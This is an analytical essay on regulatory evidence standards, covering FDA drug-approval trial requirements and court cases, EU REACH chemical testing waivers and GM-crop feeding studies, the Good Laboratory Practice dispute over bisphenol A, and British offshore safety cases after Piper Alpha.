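Hynson, which made a drug for premature labour, challenged the FDA's practice of denying a hearing to companies without a controlled study. It had at first supported the drug with a list of publications, one unpublished study and a sample testimonial letter. The Supreme Court upheld the practice in 1973, reasoning that a company without a controlled study could not succeed at a hearing. The justices limited this to precise regulations and said that denying a hearing might be improper where a requirement calls for judgement. Hynson itself got a hearing because it had since submitted more data. The case concerned the withdrawal of an approval, but the FDA's *New Drug and Antibiotic Regulations* apply much the same condition to a company that contests the refusal of a new drug.

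The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied the ruling a year later in *Cooper Laboratories, Inc. v. Commissioner, Federal Food and Drug Administration* (1974). Cooper sold an injection for shingles and defended it with affidavits from five doctors, letters from fifteen more and nine published studies. Six of the studies had no controls, and the most careful study found that the drug had no effect. In another, researchers gave 50 patients the drug and six salt water, but didn't report how they chose the six. Cooper argued that pain is subjective and that experienced doctors are the best judges of it. The judges answered that a subjective symptom calls for more careful controls. They said that neither the FDA nor a court could waive the controlled test itself, because Congress had required it. They added that the FDA did not have to prove the drug useless.

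Cooper had ample warning. The FDA had published its criteria in 1970, spent two years discussing the missing evidence with the company and then criticised each item in writing. The e-cigarette makers of 2021 got nothing comparable. The Supreme Court also required the FDA to read all the evidence. It told appeals courts to check that the agency had described each study accurately and had found a defect that conclusively disqualified the study.

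### Why two trials

The statute speaks of "investigations" in the plural, and the FDA long took this to mean at least two. A second trial guards against a fluke in the first. By convention, a trial succeeds if a useless drug would produce such a favourable result by chance no more than 2.5 per cent of the time. For a useless drug, then,

$$P(\text{passes one trial}) = 0.025$$

$$P(\text{passes two trials}) = 0.025 \times 0.025 = 0.000625$$

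One useless drug in 40 gets through a single trial, but only one in 1,600 gets through two.

The multiplication assumes that the drug has no effect, that each trial has one main outcome that the researchers fixed beforehand, that the company runs exactly two trials, and that a fluke in one trial does not make a fluke in the other more likely. Companies can easily break the third assumption. If a company runs five trials of a useless drug and submits the best two, the chance that both succeeded is about 0.6 per cent, nearly ten times the figure above. The fourth assumption fails when both trials share a flaw. For example, if patients in both trials can guess from the side effects who is getting the real drug, both trials may succeed for that reason, which the calculation does not account for.

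Requiring a second trial also keeps some effective drugs from being approved. If an effective drug has a 90 per cent chance of passing each trial, its chance of passing both is 81 per cent. The company can compensate by enrolling more patients or trying again, but either takes more money and time.

### From two trials to one

In 1997 Congress confirmed that the FDA could accept one adequate and well-controlled trial together with confirmatory evidence. That evidence might come from laboratory work on how the drug acts, animal experiments, results in a related disease or experience with similar drugs. The FDA had already begun to accept single trials for rare and fatal diseases, where companies struggle to recruit enough patients for two.

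It had also begun to accept indirect measures. Under accelerated approval, introduced in 1992, a company may show that its drug changes a surrogate endpoint, such as a blood test or the size of a tumour, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run another trial to confirm the benefit. This can save years when the outcome that matters is survival. Surrogates are now used well beyond this route. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* reports a study of two decades of adult cancer approvals, most of which were ordinary approvals that extended a drug to new uses on surrogate evidence.

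*Clinical Trial Evidence Supporting FDA Approval of Novel Therapeutic Agents* (Downing et al., 2014) measured how far the two-trial expectation had already weakened. It counted the pivotal trials, those meant to prove effectiveness, behind the new drugs that the FDA approved from 2005 to 2012. About 37 per cent of the approved uses rested on a single pivotal trial, and 45 per cent rested entirely on trials with surrogate endpoints. The median was still two trials per use, and most of the trials were randomised and blinded. The single-trial share has since grown to roughly 60 per cent of first-of-a-kind drugs over the last five years, according to The Independent's *FDA will drop two-study requirement for new drug approvals* (2026), though this figure counts drugs, while Downing counted uses. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) also found that from 2017 approvals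 most often rested on one study.

The formal change came on 18 February 2026, when Prasad and Makary (2026) declared in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would be the agency's "new default standard". Martin Makary was the FDA's commissioner and Vinay Prasad ran its centre for vaccines and other biological products. The agency could still demand a second trial, for instance when nobody understands how a drug works or when the first trial has a weakness. Janet Woodcock, who led the FDA's drug centre for more than 20 years, supported the change and expected it to matter mainly for common diseases, since the FDA already approved cancer and rare-disease drugs on one trial.

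The FDA announced the policy in a medical journal article, an unusual place to announce a rule. *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that former senior officials objected to how the agency had developed and announced it. In June, the agency published a draft for public comment, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (FDA, 2026). The draft lists one trial with confirmatory evidence ahead of two or more trials. The one-trial option can be either a sound trial with strong confirmatory evidence or a "highly persuasive" trial with early-phase evidence. The FDA's official notice of the draft is more cautious than the article. It does not use the word "default", and it presents the draft as clarifying how companies in any disease area can rely on one trial. In late August, the FDA still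 listed the document as a non-binding draft.

Prasad and Makary's argument depends on how many useless drugs reach a final trial. They contend that two trials made sense when companies tested substances without knowing how they worked, but that modern laboratory science eliminates hopeless candidates earlier. A calculation with invented but plausible numbers shows how much this could matter. It assumes that a working drug passes a trial 90 per cent of the time and a useless one 2.5 per cent of the time. It also assumes that 90 per cent of working drugs and 30 per cent of useless ones produce some encouraging laboratory finding, whether or not they pass the trial. The table gives the percentage of useless drugs among those that meet each standard.

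| Share of tested drugs that work | One trial | One trial plus the laboratory finding | Two trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 20% | 7.7% | 0.7% |
| 1 in 2 | 2.7% | 0.9% | 0.08% |

Better science before the trial clearly helps, and in the second row one trial may well be enough. But the laboratory finding is a poor substitute for a second trial, because a working drug is 36 times as likely as a useless one to pass a trial and only three times as likely to produce the finding. In 2017 the FDA published 22 cases in which a large trial contradicted encouraging results from a smaller one, and in 21 of them the product's effectiveness was in doubt. The agency picked these cases as illustrations, so they can't be used to estimate a failure rate, but they are a reason to be wary when early-phase evidence is the only support for a single trial.

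A single trial can also provide much stronger evidence than the 2.5 per cent threshold requires. If a useless drug would produce the trial's result by chance less than once in 1,600 trials, that trial protects against flukes as well as two ordinary successes do, though not against a flaw in the trial itself. Prasad and Makary say the FDA will examine the single trial more closely, particularly its comparison group and main outcome. They are right that a second bad trial adds little, but the life-sciences adviser Deva Puranam warns, in European Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA policy sets new clinical trial requirements for drug approvals*, that regulators will mistake outlying results for breakthroughs. He would accept a single trial if it were larger and more rigorous and if the FDA enforced its requirements for studies after approval.

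### Approvals over reviewers' objections

The FDA's leaders have sometimes approved a drug after the agency's own scientists concluded that the evidence fell short. One such drug was eteplirsen, which Sarepta developed for some boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal disease in which muscles waste away for lack of the protein dystrophin. Sarepta's main trial had 12 boys. After a short period with a placebo group, all of them took the drug, and the company compared their walking with records of untreated boys. Duchenne was not an obvious candidate for this kind of historical control, because walking ability varies between boys and depends partly on effort. A larger trial was possible, since a rival company had recruited 186 boys with the same type of mutation for a placebo-controlled trial of its own drug.

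Reviewers recommended refusal, and in April 2016 an outside advisory committee narrowly voted against the drug after hearing from dozens of patients and relatives. Woodcock overruled the reviewers and granted accelerated approval that September because the drug raised dystrophin, on average from 0.16 to 0.44 per cent of the normal level in one group of treated boys. A senior reviewer appealed to the commissioner, who let Woodcock's decision stand. Nobody knew whether such a small increase would help a boy walk for longer, and the confirmatory trial that the FDA required ran years late. The approval gave families hope and possibly a benefit, but it also removed much of Sarepta's incentive to find out whether the drug worked.

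Biogen ran the two trials for aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, but stopped both in 2019 because an interim analysis predicted failure. It then analysed the fuller data and found that patients on the high dose had declined somewhat more slowly than those on placebo in one trial but not in the other, although both had the same design. The FDA's statistical reviewer opposed approval. In November 2020 the advisory committee voted on whether the favourable trial could serve as the main evidence of effectiveness. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and none voted yes.

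The FDA approved the drug anyway in June 2021. It granted accelerated approval because aducanumab removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's, though it had not asked the committee to vote on that basis. Three committee members resigned. Biogen abandoned the drug in 2024 before finishing the confirmatory trial. The second trial had served its purpose by casting doubt on a success that might have been chance, but using amyloid removal as a surrogate for clinical benefit let the FDA approve the drug despite that doubt. The surrogate was not unreasonable, since lecanemab, another drug that removes amyloid, modestly slowed patients' decline in a large trial in 2022. But that trial is not evidence that aducanumab works, and it came after the FDA's decision.

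Accelerated approval has also had clear successes. The FDA approved imatinib for a form of leukaemia in 2001 based on blood counts, and Prasad and Makary point out that deaths from the disease then fell so sharply that the change shows in national statistics. Such successes differ from other accelerated approvals in the size of the effect and in how well scientists understood the link between the surrogate and the disease. In 2022, Congress responded to the late confirmatory trials by letting the FDA require that a trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval.

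### Refusal to file

The FDA can also turn an application away before reviewing it. Staff have about 60 days after an application arrives to decide whether it is complete enough to review. If it is not, they send a refusal-to-file letter, and the company can fix the gap and resubmit. This process suits missing reports or unreadable data much better than disputes over a trial's quality, because reviewers have to study a trial to judge it.

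In February 2026 the FDA's vaccine centre, under Prasad, refused to file Moderna's application for an mRNA influenza vaccine. Moderna had tested the vaccine against a licensed standard-dose vaccine in a randomised trial of about 40,000 adults aged 50 and over. In its refusal letter, as quoted by European Pharmaceutical Review, the centre wrote that there was no adequate and well-controlled study because the comparison "does not reflect the best-available standard of care". American health authorities recommend stronger vaccines for people over 65, so the objection had some substance for that group, but much less for people aged 50 to 64. Moderna's chief executive, Stéphane Bancel, replied that the comparison vaccine was FDA-approved and that the vaccine centre had agreed to the study before it began.

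About a week later, the FDA reversed itself and agreed to review the application, on condition that Moderna run an additional study in older adults once the vaccine is on sale. The reversal came in the same week as the one-trial announcement, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*, and critics noticed the contrast between easier rules for drugs and harder ones for vaccines. But Prasad was at least consistent about weak comparisons, since he and Makary also complain in their article about companies that compare new drugs with treatments Americans no longer use. Refusing to review the application was the worse fault. Under the FDA's drug regulation, an active control need only be a "known effective therapy", not the best one available, and whether a weaker comparison is good enough for a given age group should be judged during a review. The FDA could have asked for the post-marketing study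 in older adults from the start.

### Innovation, delay and trust

The economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known attack on the 1962 law in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). Companies had introduced about 40 new chemical compounds a year as medicines in the decade before the law and about 16 a year afterwards. Peltzman used earlier market conditions to estimate how many would have appeared without the law, and attributed nearly all of the shortfall to it. He thought ineffective drugs had been a minor problem because doctors would soon stop prescribing them. He estimated that patients lost far more by going without new drugs than they saved by avoiding ineffective ones.

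Later work supports a weaker version of this claim. The number of new drugs had started falling before 1962, and it also fell in other countries. In 1978, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain and found that research productivity had fallen in both, but considerably more in the United States. The law probably explains part of the decline. Peltzman's confidence in doctors is also hard to reconcile with the expert panels' findings. Some of the 70 per cent of claims without substantial evidence were no doubt true, but if prescribing experience had reliably exposed useless drugs, the panels should have rejected fewer claims.

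Delay was the other early complaint. In the 1970s the physician William Wardell described a "drug lag": British patients got some important medicines, including several heart drugs, years before Americans did. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers, and the lag reversed. Downing and colleagues reported in 2012 that the FDA reviewed new drugs faster than its European and Canadian counterparts, and that nearly two-thirds of the drugs approved in both the United States and Europe reached Americans first. Since the controlled-trial rule was still in force, much of the old delay must have come from slow reviewing. But trials still take years, and Prasad and Makary cite estimates of $30 million to $150 million for a single pivotal study. A company will sometimes drop a useful drug for a small market rather than pay for two such studies.

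People with rare or fatal diseases have the best case against a uniform standard. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat calculated which false-approval rate would do patients the least expected harm, given how deadly each disease is. For pancreatic cancer it was between 24 and 28 per cent, about ten times the usual 2.5 per cent. For prostate cancer it was stricter than usual, between 1.2 and 1.5 per cent. The FDA partly accepts this reasoning. Its June notice allows somewhat greater uncertainty in critical settings because rejecting or delaying an effective therapy also does harm. In the same year it proposed a separate route for individualised therapies, which Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a "Plausible Mechanism" Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026) describes. But Isakov and colleagues change only how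 strong a trial's result must be. They still assume a randomised trial, and Sarepta had only a historical comparison.

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter defends the rule on the grounds that approval creates trust in drugs, a benefit Peltzman left out. He makes this case in *Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of the FDA, and in a model he published that year with Justin Grimmer and Eric Lomazoff. Patients can seldom tell from their own experience whether a drug works, because many would have recovered anyway. When useless drugs are sold alongside good ones, doctors and patients have reason to doubt them all. A demanding test gives them reason to trust the drugs that pass, so it may increase sales of those drugs and reward the research behind them.

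Carpenter's argument is hard to test because every rich country now requires evidence of effectiveness. Americans spend tens of billions of dollars a year on dietary supplements that need no such evidence, so trust in a regulator is not essential to sales. Sales of prescription drugs depend more on doctors and insurers, and the case of aducanumab offers some support for Carpenter. After the FDA approved the drug against its advisers' judgement, the Cleveland Clinic declined to give it to patients, and Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, later agreed to pay for it only in clinical trials. Biogen sold about $3 million worth in 2021. The initial price of $56,000 a year and the risk of brain swelling also put buyers off, so doubts about the evidence explain only part of the failure.

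## Chemicals and genetically modified crops in the EU: test lists with waivers

European chemicals law names dozens of specific tests, far more than American drug law does, but nearly all of them are presumptive requirements, which a company can leave out if it gives a good enough reason. The EU has been stricter about genetically modified (GM) crops. In 2013 it made one feeding study compulsory, although its own food-safety scientists had wanted that study only where there was cause for concern. Regulators have also argued about whether to discount studies from laboratories that do not follow a formal quality system, most bitterly over bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics.

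### The list and the ways around it

The EU's main chemicals law is REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals), the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2006). Article 5, headed "No data, no market", bars a company from making a substance in the EU or putting it on the market until the company has registered it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). Registration is required from one tonne a year for each manufacturer or importer, and four annexes add tests as the tonnage rises.

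| Annex | Tonnes a year | Examples of the tests it adds |
|---|---|---|
| VII | 1 or more | Mutations in bacteria, skin and eye irritation, short-term toxicity to water fleas |
| VIII | 10 or more | 28-day toxicity study in rats, screening test for effects on reproduction |
| IX | 100 or more | 90-day toxicity study in rats, study of effects on the unborn |
| X | 1,000 or more | Study of effects on the unborn in a second species, fuller reproduction study |

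Basing test requirements on tonnage spares small producers the most expensive tests, but tonnage is a rough stand-in for exposure. Five tonnes of an ingredient in household sprays may reach more people than 5,000 tonnes that never leave a sealed plant.

A company that wants to leave out a test must justify what REACH calls an adaptation. Some exceptions apply only to a single test. For example, a company does not have to run a 90-day study if a reliable longer one exists. Annex XI adds general grounds for leaving out a test: it is scientifically unnecessary, it is technically impossible, or exposure is too low for the test to matter. To show that a test is unnecessary, the company can use older data, cell cultures, computer models or read-across, which means predicting a substance's effects from tests on a similar one.

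Annex XI also allows a company to argue from the weight of evidence. The annex, reproduced in *General Rules for Adaptation of the Standard Testing Regime* (2020), accepts that "several independent sources of information" may together support a conclusion that none of them could support alone. The word "independent" matters a great deal here. Suppose a clean 90-day study is eight times as likely for a harmless substance as for a harmful one. Suppose also that a clean 28-day study, a reassuring computer prediction and a reassuring result from a similar chemical are each only twice as likely. Together they are worth

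$$2 \times 2 \times 2 = 8$$

which equals the missing study. But if the computer model learned from data on that same similar chemical, the last two results are nearly one result, and the total falls towards 4.

ECHA interprets the provision strictly in its decisions. It expects the combined sources to cover what the missing test would have covered. For a 90-day study, that means effects on many organs after an exposure of comparable length. The FDA treated substitutes for e-cigarette trials in much the same way, and a file with breadth but little depth is insufficient under either approach.

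The low-exposure ground differs in that a mitigation can replace a test. A company that can show a substance stays in closed equipment for its whole life may omit some of the longer animal studies without having to show that the substance is harmless.

The Commission revised Annex XI in 2021. According to the recitals on EUR-Lex, the rules on existing data, weight of evidence and the grouping of similar substances had been ambiguous, and people were unsure what counted as existing data.

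### One rat study from start to finish

If a company makes 150 tonnes of a solvent a year, Annex IX calls for a 90-day study, in which a laboratory gives rats a daily dose and then examines their blood and organs. A standard design has ten males and ten females at each dose level.

If no such study exists, the company must send ECHA a proposal before ordering any of the longer animal tests in Annexes IX and X. ECHA publishes the proposal so that anyone with relevant data can come forward, and then permits, changes or rejects the test. Unusually for a required-evidence system, the regulator can stop an applicant from producing evidence on the required list, because a needless test kills animals.

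The company may instead argue for read-across from a similar solvent that another firm has already tested. It has to explain why the two substances should behave alike in the body, preferably with some data on both.

Either way, the registration then goes through a completeness check of about three weeks. Software does most of the checking, and since 2016 staff have looked at some entries by hand. The check confirms that each required item contains a study, a proposal or a justification. REACH expressly forbids judging quality at this stage, so a registration with a weak read-across argument can pass, and the company can then start selling.

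ECHA judges the argument only if it later picks the file for a compliance check. Its scientists may then reject the read-across and draft a decision ordering the 90-day study. The company can comment, and national authorities can propose changes before the decision becomes final. The study and report often take another year or more, and the company can keep selling the solvent throughout. If the company ignores the decision, national inspectors have to act, since ECHA has no general power to cancel a registration for poor data.

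"No data, no market" therefore describes the first check better than the whole system. A company must put something in every box to enter the market, and a regulator may or may not read the entries afterwards.

### How many files fall short

Companies rely on adaptations more than on experiments. In ECHA's latest report on animal testing alternatives, which covers registrations from 2008 to July 2025, adaptations make up 36.7 per cent of the information and experimental studies 31.9 per cent. These figures come from a summary by the consultancy CIRS, *ECHA Releases Sixth REACH Report on Animal Testing Alternatives* (2026), which does not break down the remainder. Read-across accounts for 24.4 per cent and weight of evidence for 3.2 per cent. The journal ALTEX reported that in ECHA's survey two reports earlier, which covered more than 12,000 substances, companies had used at least one adaptation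 for about 70 per cent of them.

These substitutes work better for some tests than for others. Cell-based methods made up 89.4 per cent of new skin-irritation studies between 2022 and 2025, and few toxicologists would want to return to testing on rabbits. There is no comparable replacement for animal studies of long-term toxicity, reproductive harm or cancer. Companies rely most on read-across for these effects, and CIRS reports that their justifications often do not meet the legal requirements, after which ECHA asks for the animal study.

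When ECHA does check a file, it usually finds something missing:

- In 2018 it checked 286 registrations and asked for more information in 211 cases, or 74 per cent, according to CIRS's *ECHA Asks Registrants to Improve REACH Data Compliance*.
- In 2023 it carried out 301 checks, covering more than 1,750 registrations, and adopted 251 decisions, according to Textination's *ECHA* (2024).
- From 2021 to 2025 it issued 1,198 decisions with 6,693 requests for information, between five and six for each decision, according to CIRS's *ECHA Releases Five Year Operation Report on REACH and CLP Regulations* (2026).
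- In 2025 it looked at 13 files from companies that had opted out of submitting data jointly with other makers of the same substance, and almost all failed, according to ChemLinked's *ECHA Updates REACH Evaluation Statistics in 2025* (2026).

ECHA picks files it suspects have gaps, so three in four is not the failure rate for all registrations. The totals also combine rejected adaptations with other defects, so they can't be used to calculate a rejection rate for adaptations alone. They do show that thousands of gaps got through the completeness check.

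Most companies correct their registrations when told to. In slides reviewing more than ten years of evaluation, ECHA counted 1,442 completed cases, of which 1,235 ended with compliant information. But ECHA checks registrations slowly. According to Textination, it had checked about 15,000 by the end of 2023, or 21 per cent of full registrations, and that was after the legal target rose from 5 to 20 per cent in 2019. If a company has a one-in-five chance of a check, and the usual penalty is an order to run the test it should have run anyway, it risks little by submitting a weak read-across argument. Some companies no doubt use read-across because they think the animal study is pointless, but the completeness check cannot distinguish them from companies counting on not being checked.

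Animal-welfare groups make the opposite complaint. Humane World for Animals says that REACH is supposed to require animal tests only as a last resort, but contains long lists of them that regulators "rigidly" enforce. The figures fit both complaints, because ECHA is strict with the files it examines but has not examined most of them.

### The revision that did not come

In 2020 the Commission promised to revise REACH, partly to make registrations more complete. Its plans included letting ECHA revoke a company's registration if its file did not meet the requirements, which would have made submitting an inadequate file much less attractive. The Commission postponed the proposal several times. In September 2025 its own Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews the quality of draft laws, rejected a first version. National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision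 of REACH* (2026) reports that on 27 April 2026 Commissioner Jessika Roswall told members of the European Parliament that there would be no proposal. She argued that companies needed legal certainty.

Chemical industry associations welcomed the decision. Critics pointed to lobbying. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory counted 93 meetings that members of the Commission held with industry and 14 that they held with civil society, according to the Food Packaging Forum's *REACH reform suspended*.

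The Commission can amend the annexes, including the test lists, through comitology, a procedure in which it adopts technical changes with a committee of national officials. The Council of the European Union's *REACH Regulation* (2026), a background paper from June, suggests using this procedure to add data requirements for newly recognised hazards. According to National Law Review's *Is the Mixture Assessment Factor Still on the REACH Agenda?* (2026), it was still unclear in late summer which changes the Commission would choose, and the registration of polymers, a large group that REACH exempts, no longer appeared to be under consideration. In June the European Commission also published its *Roadmap towards phasing out animal testing for chemical safety assessments* (2026). If the plan succeeds, companies will rely even more on the kinds of argument that ECHA now often rejects.

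The Council's paper also reports that inspectors in 29 countries carried out 2,603 checks and found that one in three substances in imported mixtures lacked the required registration. No test list can solve this problem, because the evidence rule applies only to firms that submit an application, as with disposable e-cigarettes in the United States.

### Ninety days of GM maize

The EU uses almost the same 90-day study for GM crops, except that the laboratory feeds the rats the whole food, ground into their diet, instead of measured doses of a single chemical. A company that wants to sell a GM plant as food or feed applies under a 2003 law. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) then assesses the risk, and the Commission and national governments decide.

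EFSA's scientists start by comparing the GM plant with its closest conventional relative. They look at the inserted DNA, the new protein, how the plant grows and its levels of nutrients and natural toxins. Their guidance called for a feeding study only if this comparison found a difference that needed explaining. Implementing Regulation 503/2013 required the study for every plant with a single new genetic modification. Several governments had pressed for more testing, and the Commission hoped the requirement would reassure the public.

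Public alarm was high at the time. In September 2012 the French biologist Gilles-Éric Séralini and colleagues published photographs of rats with large tumours and blamed the herbicide-tolerant maize NK603 and the herbicide Roundup. They used ten rats of each sex in each group, from a strain that often develops tumours in old age. EFSA found the study inadequate, and the journal retracted it in 2013 as inconclusive, though another journal republished it the next year.

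The regulation required the Commission to review the feeding requirement by mid-2016 and to follow GRACE, an EU research project that was evaluating the feeding test itself. The GRACE researchers fed rats MON810, an insect-resistant maize, at up to 33 per cent of their diet in two 90-day studies and one year-long study. They found no harm from the maize and concluded that a feeding study is worth running only when earlier analysis has identified a specific question for it to answer.

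A second EU project, G-TwYST, examined Séralini's claims. Pablo Steinberg and colleagues fed rats NK603 maize, grown with and without Roundup, in two 90-day studies and a two-year study of chronic toxicity and cancer. In one of the 90-day studies, the maize made up as much as 50 per cent of the diet. Their 2019 paper in *Archives of Toxicology* reported no adverse effects from the maize, and the project likewise advised against routine feeding studies.

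The critics' main point is that animals can't be fed a high enough dose. Toxicologists usually look for a dose of a chemical that does no harm to animals and is at least 100 times what people take in. Nobody can do that with maize, because a rat that eats too much of it becomes malnourished. A 250-gram rat that eats 20 grams of food a day, a third of it maize, gets about 27 grams of maize per kilogram of body weight. A 70-kilogram person who eats 100 grams of maize a day gets about 1.4 grams per kilogram. The rat's dose is only about 19 times the person's, and the new protein is usually a tiny part of the maize.

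The study is also prone to error in both directions. If a harmful plant injured one rat in 20, the chance that a group of 20 would contain no injured animal is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

If the laboratory tested 100 independent measurements on a harmless plant at the usual 5 per cent significance level, it would expect five false alarms. Real measurements are often correlated, so the number will vary, but some odd results are almost certain. If no question was set in advance, reviewers have to decide afterwards which results matter, and opponents will suspect them of explaining away the awkward ones. The campaign group Testbiotech accused GRACE of this and criticised its scientists' links with industry.

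Defenders of the requirement reply that an unintended change may give no specific reason for concern. The comparison of composition covers a fixed list of substances, so it would miss a new toxin that isn't on the list. Rats in a feeding study eat the whole plant, including any substances the comparison missed. The study also costs little compared with developing a GM crop.

GRACE and G-TwYST cannot fully answer this question because they tested two crops that most scientists already thought safe. Their results are good evidence about those crops, but weaker evidence about whether 90 days of feeding would reveal a dangerous one. Still, the critics seem to have the better case, since the few known hazards suggest that targeted tests work well. In the 1990s researchers examined a soybean that carried a Brazil-nut gene. Because people can be allergic to Brazil nuts, they tested the new protein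 on blood serum from allergic patients. The serum reacted, revealing an allergy risk that a routine rat study is poorly suited to find, and the company dropped the soybean.

Requiring the study didn't produce much political agreement either. After 2013, as before, national governments seldom reached the majority needed to approve or reject a GM crop, and the Commission usually had to decide alone. The 2016 review date passed with the requirement still in force. A general clause lets applicants, in principle, omit scientifically unnecessary information, but it is of little use for a study that the Commission made compulsory despite scientific advice that it was often unnecessary.

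### Bisphenol A and the rules of the laboratory

A rule can also screen evidence by how a laboratory produced it. REACH requires new toxicity tests to follow Good Laboratory Practice (GLP), a quality system under which a laboratory must write down its plan in advance, calibrate its instruments, keep its raw data and samples, and allow inspectors to check them. GLP grew out of a scandal in the 1970s, when American inspectors discovered that Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, which tested chemicals for many large companies, had invented data and replaced dead animals without recording it. The FDA issued GLP rules in 1978, and other countries followed. A court convicted three former Industrial Bio-Test officials in 1983.

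These rules make fraud harder and let a regulator reconstruct what happened. They do not ensure that the researchers chose a suitable animal or measured the right thing. University laboratories rarely follow them, because the paperwork is expensive and academic journals do not require it.

Bisphenol A (BPA), which manufacturers used in plastic bottles and the linings of food cans, can imitate the hormone oestrogen. In *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices as a Criterion for Selecting Data* (2009), John Peterson Myers, Frederick vom Saal and colleagues complained that the FDA and EFSA had relied on two industry-funded GLP studies to call BPA safe. The agencies had given little weight to hundreds of publicly funded studies, many of which reported harm at low doses. Myers and colleagues argued that the two GLP studies were weak science despite their good records.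 One used a strain of rat that responds poorly to oestrogen. In the other, the untreated male mice had unusually heavy prostates, which could have hidden an effect of BPA on that organ.

The toxicologist Rochelle Tyl, who had led both studies, replied in the same journal that year. Her teams had given several doses by mouth to large groups of animals over more than one generation. Many of the academic studies used few animals and only one or two doses, and some injected the chemical, although people mostly swallow it. Some also counted pups from one litter as independent, which makes a chance difference between mothers look like an effect of the chemical. Other scientists added in letters that GLP was never meant to guarantee a good design and that regulators judge design separately.

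Both sides had a point, and American agencies tried to settle the dispute with a joint project called CLARITY-BPA. The FDA raised and dosed the rats under GLP, ran its own standard study, and sent animals and tissue to university teams, who applied more specialised methods. In 2018 the FDA's scientists reported few effects that they could attribute to BPA at low doses, while several university teams reported effects at the lowest dose. The rats had come from the same laboratory under the same quality system, so GLP could not explain the disagreement. The scientists differed over what to measure and how to interpret the results.

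EFSA's later assessments of BPA show how much the choice of evidence can affect a safety limit. In 2015 EFSA set a safe daily intake of 4 micrograms per kilogram of body weight. For its 2023 assessment it reviewed academic and industry studies by the same criteria, relied mainly on effects on immune cells in mice, and lowered the limit 20,000-fold to 0.2 nanograms. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment thought the immune findings too uncertain and proposed a limit 1,000 times higher than EFSA's. The Commission followed EFSA and in December 2024 adopted a ban on BPA in materials that touch food, with transition periods.

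The German objection may turn out to be right, and an academic study done without GLP deserves close questioning. But an agency that discounts such studies from the start will not examine them closely. REACH's written rules are fairly sensible on this point. Annex XI can admit older studies done without GLP if they are well documented and cover what the standard test would have measured. A regulator could ask the same of newer academic work and request the raw data, which would provide much of GLP's protection against fraud without excluding laboratories that cannot afford the full system.

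## British offshore and military safety cases: argument without a fixed test list

Unlike the REACH annexes, British offshore law lets an oil company choose most of its own evidence. The company must show the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator of workplace safety, that it has identified how its installation could cause a major accident and has reduced the risks as far as is reasonably practicable. The Ministry of Defence (MOD) adopted the same method for military aircraft. In 2006, a Nimrod was destroyed and 14 people died because of a hazard that the aircraft's safety case had listed but nobody had dealt with.

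### From rules to arguments after Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988, workers on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil and gas platform, started a pump without knowing that a maintenance crew had removed its safety valve. Gas escaped and exploded. The fire then burst the large gas pipes that linked the platform to its neighbours, and 167 men died.

The Department of Energy had regulated the platform through detailed rules on equipment, while also promoting oil production. Its inspectors visited in June 1987 and again in June 1988, weeks before the explosion. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, thought these inspections were "superficial to the point of being of little use" (quoted in Steinzor 2011, *Lessons from the North Sea*). He attributed this partly to understaffing and poor guidance, but he also doubted that inspections of this type could ever assess how a company managed safety.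 Checking that a pump has its valve, for example, tells an inspector little about whether the night shift will find out that the day shift has removed it.

Cullen reported in 1990, and the government accepted all 106 of his recommendations. The first changes included a new HSE division that dealt only with offshore safety (Barrell, 1992). According to HSE's guide to the later regulations, the central recommendation was that the operator or owner of every installation should submit a safety case to HSE for acceptance. Parliament gave the industry time to comply, and operating without an approved case would become an offence only after November 1995 (Jon Hudson, *New Safety Rules Challenge U.K. Operators, Regulators*).

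Peter Wilkinson, who helped HSE develop the new regime, stresses in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that Cullen asked for both safety cases and fixed rules, and got them. One rule from 1989 required an emergency shutdown valve on every sizeable pipeline that reached a platform. A version of it is still in force, and an operator can't use a good safety case to avoid fitting the valve. Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Pressing Campaign to Improve Offshore Safety* reports that after the Piper Alpha disaster companies checked 400 such valves and moved 150. Cullen also wanted every installation to have a refuge where the crew could survive a fire until they escaped, because many of the victims had died in smoke while waiting in the accommodation block. The operator must address the refuge in its safety case but can decide how to show that it would protect the crew.

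### "As low as reasonably practicable"

Operators must reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). In a 1949 coal-mining case, British judges established that the phrase requires an employer to take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Operators therefore have to justify leaving a precaution out.

HSE's *Assessment Principles for Offshore Safety Cases (APOSC)*, the 2006 guide for its assessors, gives numbers for this. As Steinzor reports them, a worker's risk of death may be as high as 1 in 1,000 a year, and "grossly disproportionate" generally means a cost of more than £6 million per death prevented, six times the £1 million value of a life. A company below the 1 in 1,000 ceiling must still take every further precaution that passes the cost test.

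The cost of one precaution shows how the test works. After Piper Alpha, companies installed another 57 subsea isolation systems, which shut off a gas pipeline on the seabed, for more than £250 million, or about £4.4 million each. The number of lives that one system must be expected to save is then

$$\frac{£4.4\text{ million}}{£6\text{ million}} \approx 0.73$$

If a pipeline fire would kill 100 people and the system lasts 25 years, the company must install it wherever it would cut the yearly chance of such a fire by at least 1 in 3,400. Without the sixfold multiplier, the threshold would be 1 in 570.

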